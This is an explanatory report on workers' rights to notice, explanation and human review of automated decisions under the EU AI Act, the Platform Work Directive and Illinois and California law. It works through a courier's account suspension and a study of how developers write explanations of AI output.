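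Employers also have a duty under the European Commission's *Article 26* to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article does not mention time or protection from blame, and it leaves employers free to organise their own resources. An officer with eight minutes for each file could argue that "support" includes enough time to check, but the text does not settle this.

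Workers subject to a high-risk system will have a right to be told about it before their employer uses it at work, and the employer must also inform their representatives. This could help a union start asking questions, but the article doesn't require the employer to get workers' agreement.

Article 86 gives individuals a right to an explanation of decisions that a firm makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, so it can apply even when a manager makes the final choice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, she can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not give her a right to a review or a correction, and it applies only where EU law does not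 already provide the same right to an explanation. AlgoSoc argues that the GDPR right may therefore limit the article's practical effect.

It is also unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives its starting date as 2 August 2026, and the omnibus did not postpone it. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk start only in December 2027. Under Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use by then only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, that would exclude today's systems from Article 86. It would also exempt their operators from the literacy duty in Article 4, which would be odd, so a court might read Article 111 more narrowly.

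The same exemption could last for years. Under the omnibus, once a vendor has lawfully sold one unit of a system, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change. A private employer could buy unchanged recruitment software in 2029 and remain outside the high-risk rules. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The AI Act leaves workers' rights under the GDPR in place. It also lets countries keep or introduce laws that are more favourable to workers (Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

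### A courier whose account is suspended

The Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, lets workers demand both an explanation and a review. Most of its rules on algorithms cover self-employed people as well as employees. According to *A window of opportunity at risk*, EU institutions say the directive aims to improve protection for more than 28 million people.

Suppose a delivery platform's software flags a courier because three customers reported missing orders in one week. He had left all three orders at the reception desk of one office building. His country has put the directive into national law.

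Under Article 9, the platform must tell the worker by his first working day that it uses automated systems, what data and main parameters they rely on, and on what grounds it may suspend an account. He should therefore know before any suspension that reports of missing orders can count against him.

Under Article 10 of the directive, only a human may decide to suspend a worker. The software may recommend suspension, but the platform breaks the rule if the software locks the worker's account without a human decision. The people who oversee the system must have the authority to override it, and the directive protects them from dismissal and discipline for doing that job. The AI Act's articles on oversight contain no such protection.

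Article 11 then requires the platform to give the courier written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. He can also discuss the facts with a contact person who has the training and authority for the role. Here he learns which orders are in dispute and can explain about the reception desk.

If that doesn't resolve the matter, he can ask the platform to review its decision. The platform has two weeks to send a precise, reasoned written reply. If the suspension infringed his rights, the platform must correct it, or compensate him if correction is impossible. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, which could mean changing the software so that several complaints from one building don't count as separate incidents.

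The courier now has someone who must answer him, but the platform reviews its own decision, and the directive does not require it to restore his account while he waits. If he earns €80 a day and works five days a week, a two-week wait costs him €800. It is unclear whether the directive only requires the platform to restore the account or also to pay for the lost days, so he may have to go to court to find out.

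He would be in a weaker position in a country that had not adopted the necessary laws. A directive tells governments what their laws must achieve, and a worker generally can't enforce it directly against a private company. Judges must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible. He could also use the GDPR if the software had suspended him on its own, but the platform would normally have a month to respond to his request and could take two more months in complex cases.

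Ius Laboris' *EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for national laws implementing the directive. CMS's *From gig to guarantee* reported that Hungary had taken no steps towards such a law, while Arthur Cox's *A practical roadmap for employer compliance with the EU Platform Work Directive* said that work on Irish legislation had begun. In Germany, unions, employers and policymakers disagreed about how to regulate platform work. All these accounts predate the deadline, so they do not show which countries met it.

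### Illinois and California

American workers' rights depend heavily on the state. In Illinois, an amendment to the Human Rights Act has required employers since 1 January 2026 to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal. The amendment also bans employers from using AI in ways that discriminate, but it gives workers no general right to an explanation or a human review.

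The privacy regulations California approved in September 2025 apply to businesses that are covered by the state's privacy law and use automated technology for significant decisions about workers, including suspension and dismissal. These businesses must comply by 1 January 2027. Workers can ask about the system's logic and how it led to the outcome. For a suspension, the business must let the worker opt out of the automated process or offer an appeal to a person with authority to overturn the decision.

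Like Article 22 of the GDPR, the Californian rules do not cover decisions in which a person is sufficiently involved, but they define what counts as sufficient. The person must know how to interpret the output, consider it alongside other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A manager who only clicks "confirm" would not qualify. A worker whose manager meets the test does not have these particular rights, even if the manager makes a mistake.

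### Explanations that comply without helping

Most of these rights also depend on somebody designing an explanation that the worker can use. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether written rules lead software developers to design such explanations. The 194 participants were graduate students, most with some experience in data science or software engineering. Each spent about eight hours designing two explanations for a device that screens people with diabetes for eye disease, one of the system in general and one of a single patient's result.

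In the first experiment, 124 participants each received one of six versions of a policy on explanations. Some versions were a single sentence, others added detailed requirements, and some also gave a purpose, such as preserving people's dignity. These differences had little effect. Participants mostly included what they already knew how to produce, such as accuracy statistics and images with highlighted areas, and often ignored the rest. Many claimed to have complied when they clearly had not.

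In the second experiment, 70 participants received the detailed policy and were told whom to write for, and their grades depended on following the policy. Compliance rose for almost every requirement, but only 20% of participants reported which personal data the system had used, and 47% explained how to report misuse or harm. Across the experiments, only four of the explanations for individual patients met the required eighth-grade reading level.

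Enforcement did even less to improve the quality of the explanations. Nahar and colleagues judged that 88% of them would make little sense to someone without machine learning expertise. One participant printed a row of SHAP values for the pixels along the top edge of the eye scan. The only clear improvement was that more explanations, especially the general ones, reflected how people would use the device. The better explanations for patients stated the result plainly and gave the next step.

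The participants were students working for a grade, with no access to nurses or patients. A company facing a large fine might hire specialists, which the students could not do, but the students had recently studied explainability, which many working developers have not. The researchers judged the explanations themselves instead of testing them on the intended readers. The two experiments also took place in different semesters, so enforcement may not explain every difference between them.

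The courier's platform could have the same problem. Its notice might read, "Delivery anomaly score 0.91; suspension threshold 0.85." That could be accurate and still leave him with no idea what to dispute. If the notice listed the three orders and where to send proof of delivery, he could ask the receptionist for a statement that afternoon. Nahar and colleagues recommend that developers test explanations on the people who will use them. A regulator could do the same by showing a sample notice to a few couriers and asking what they would do next.
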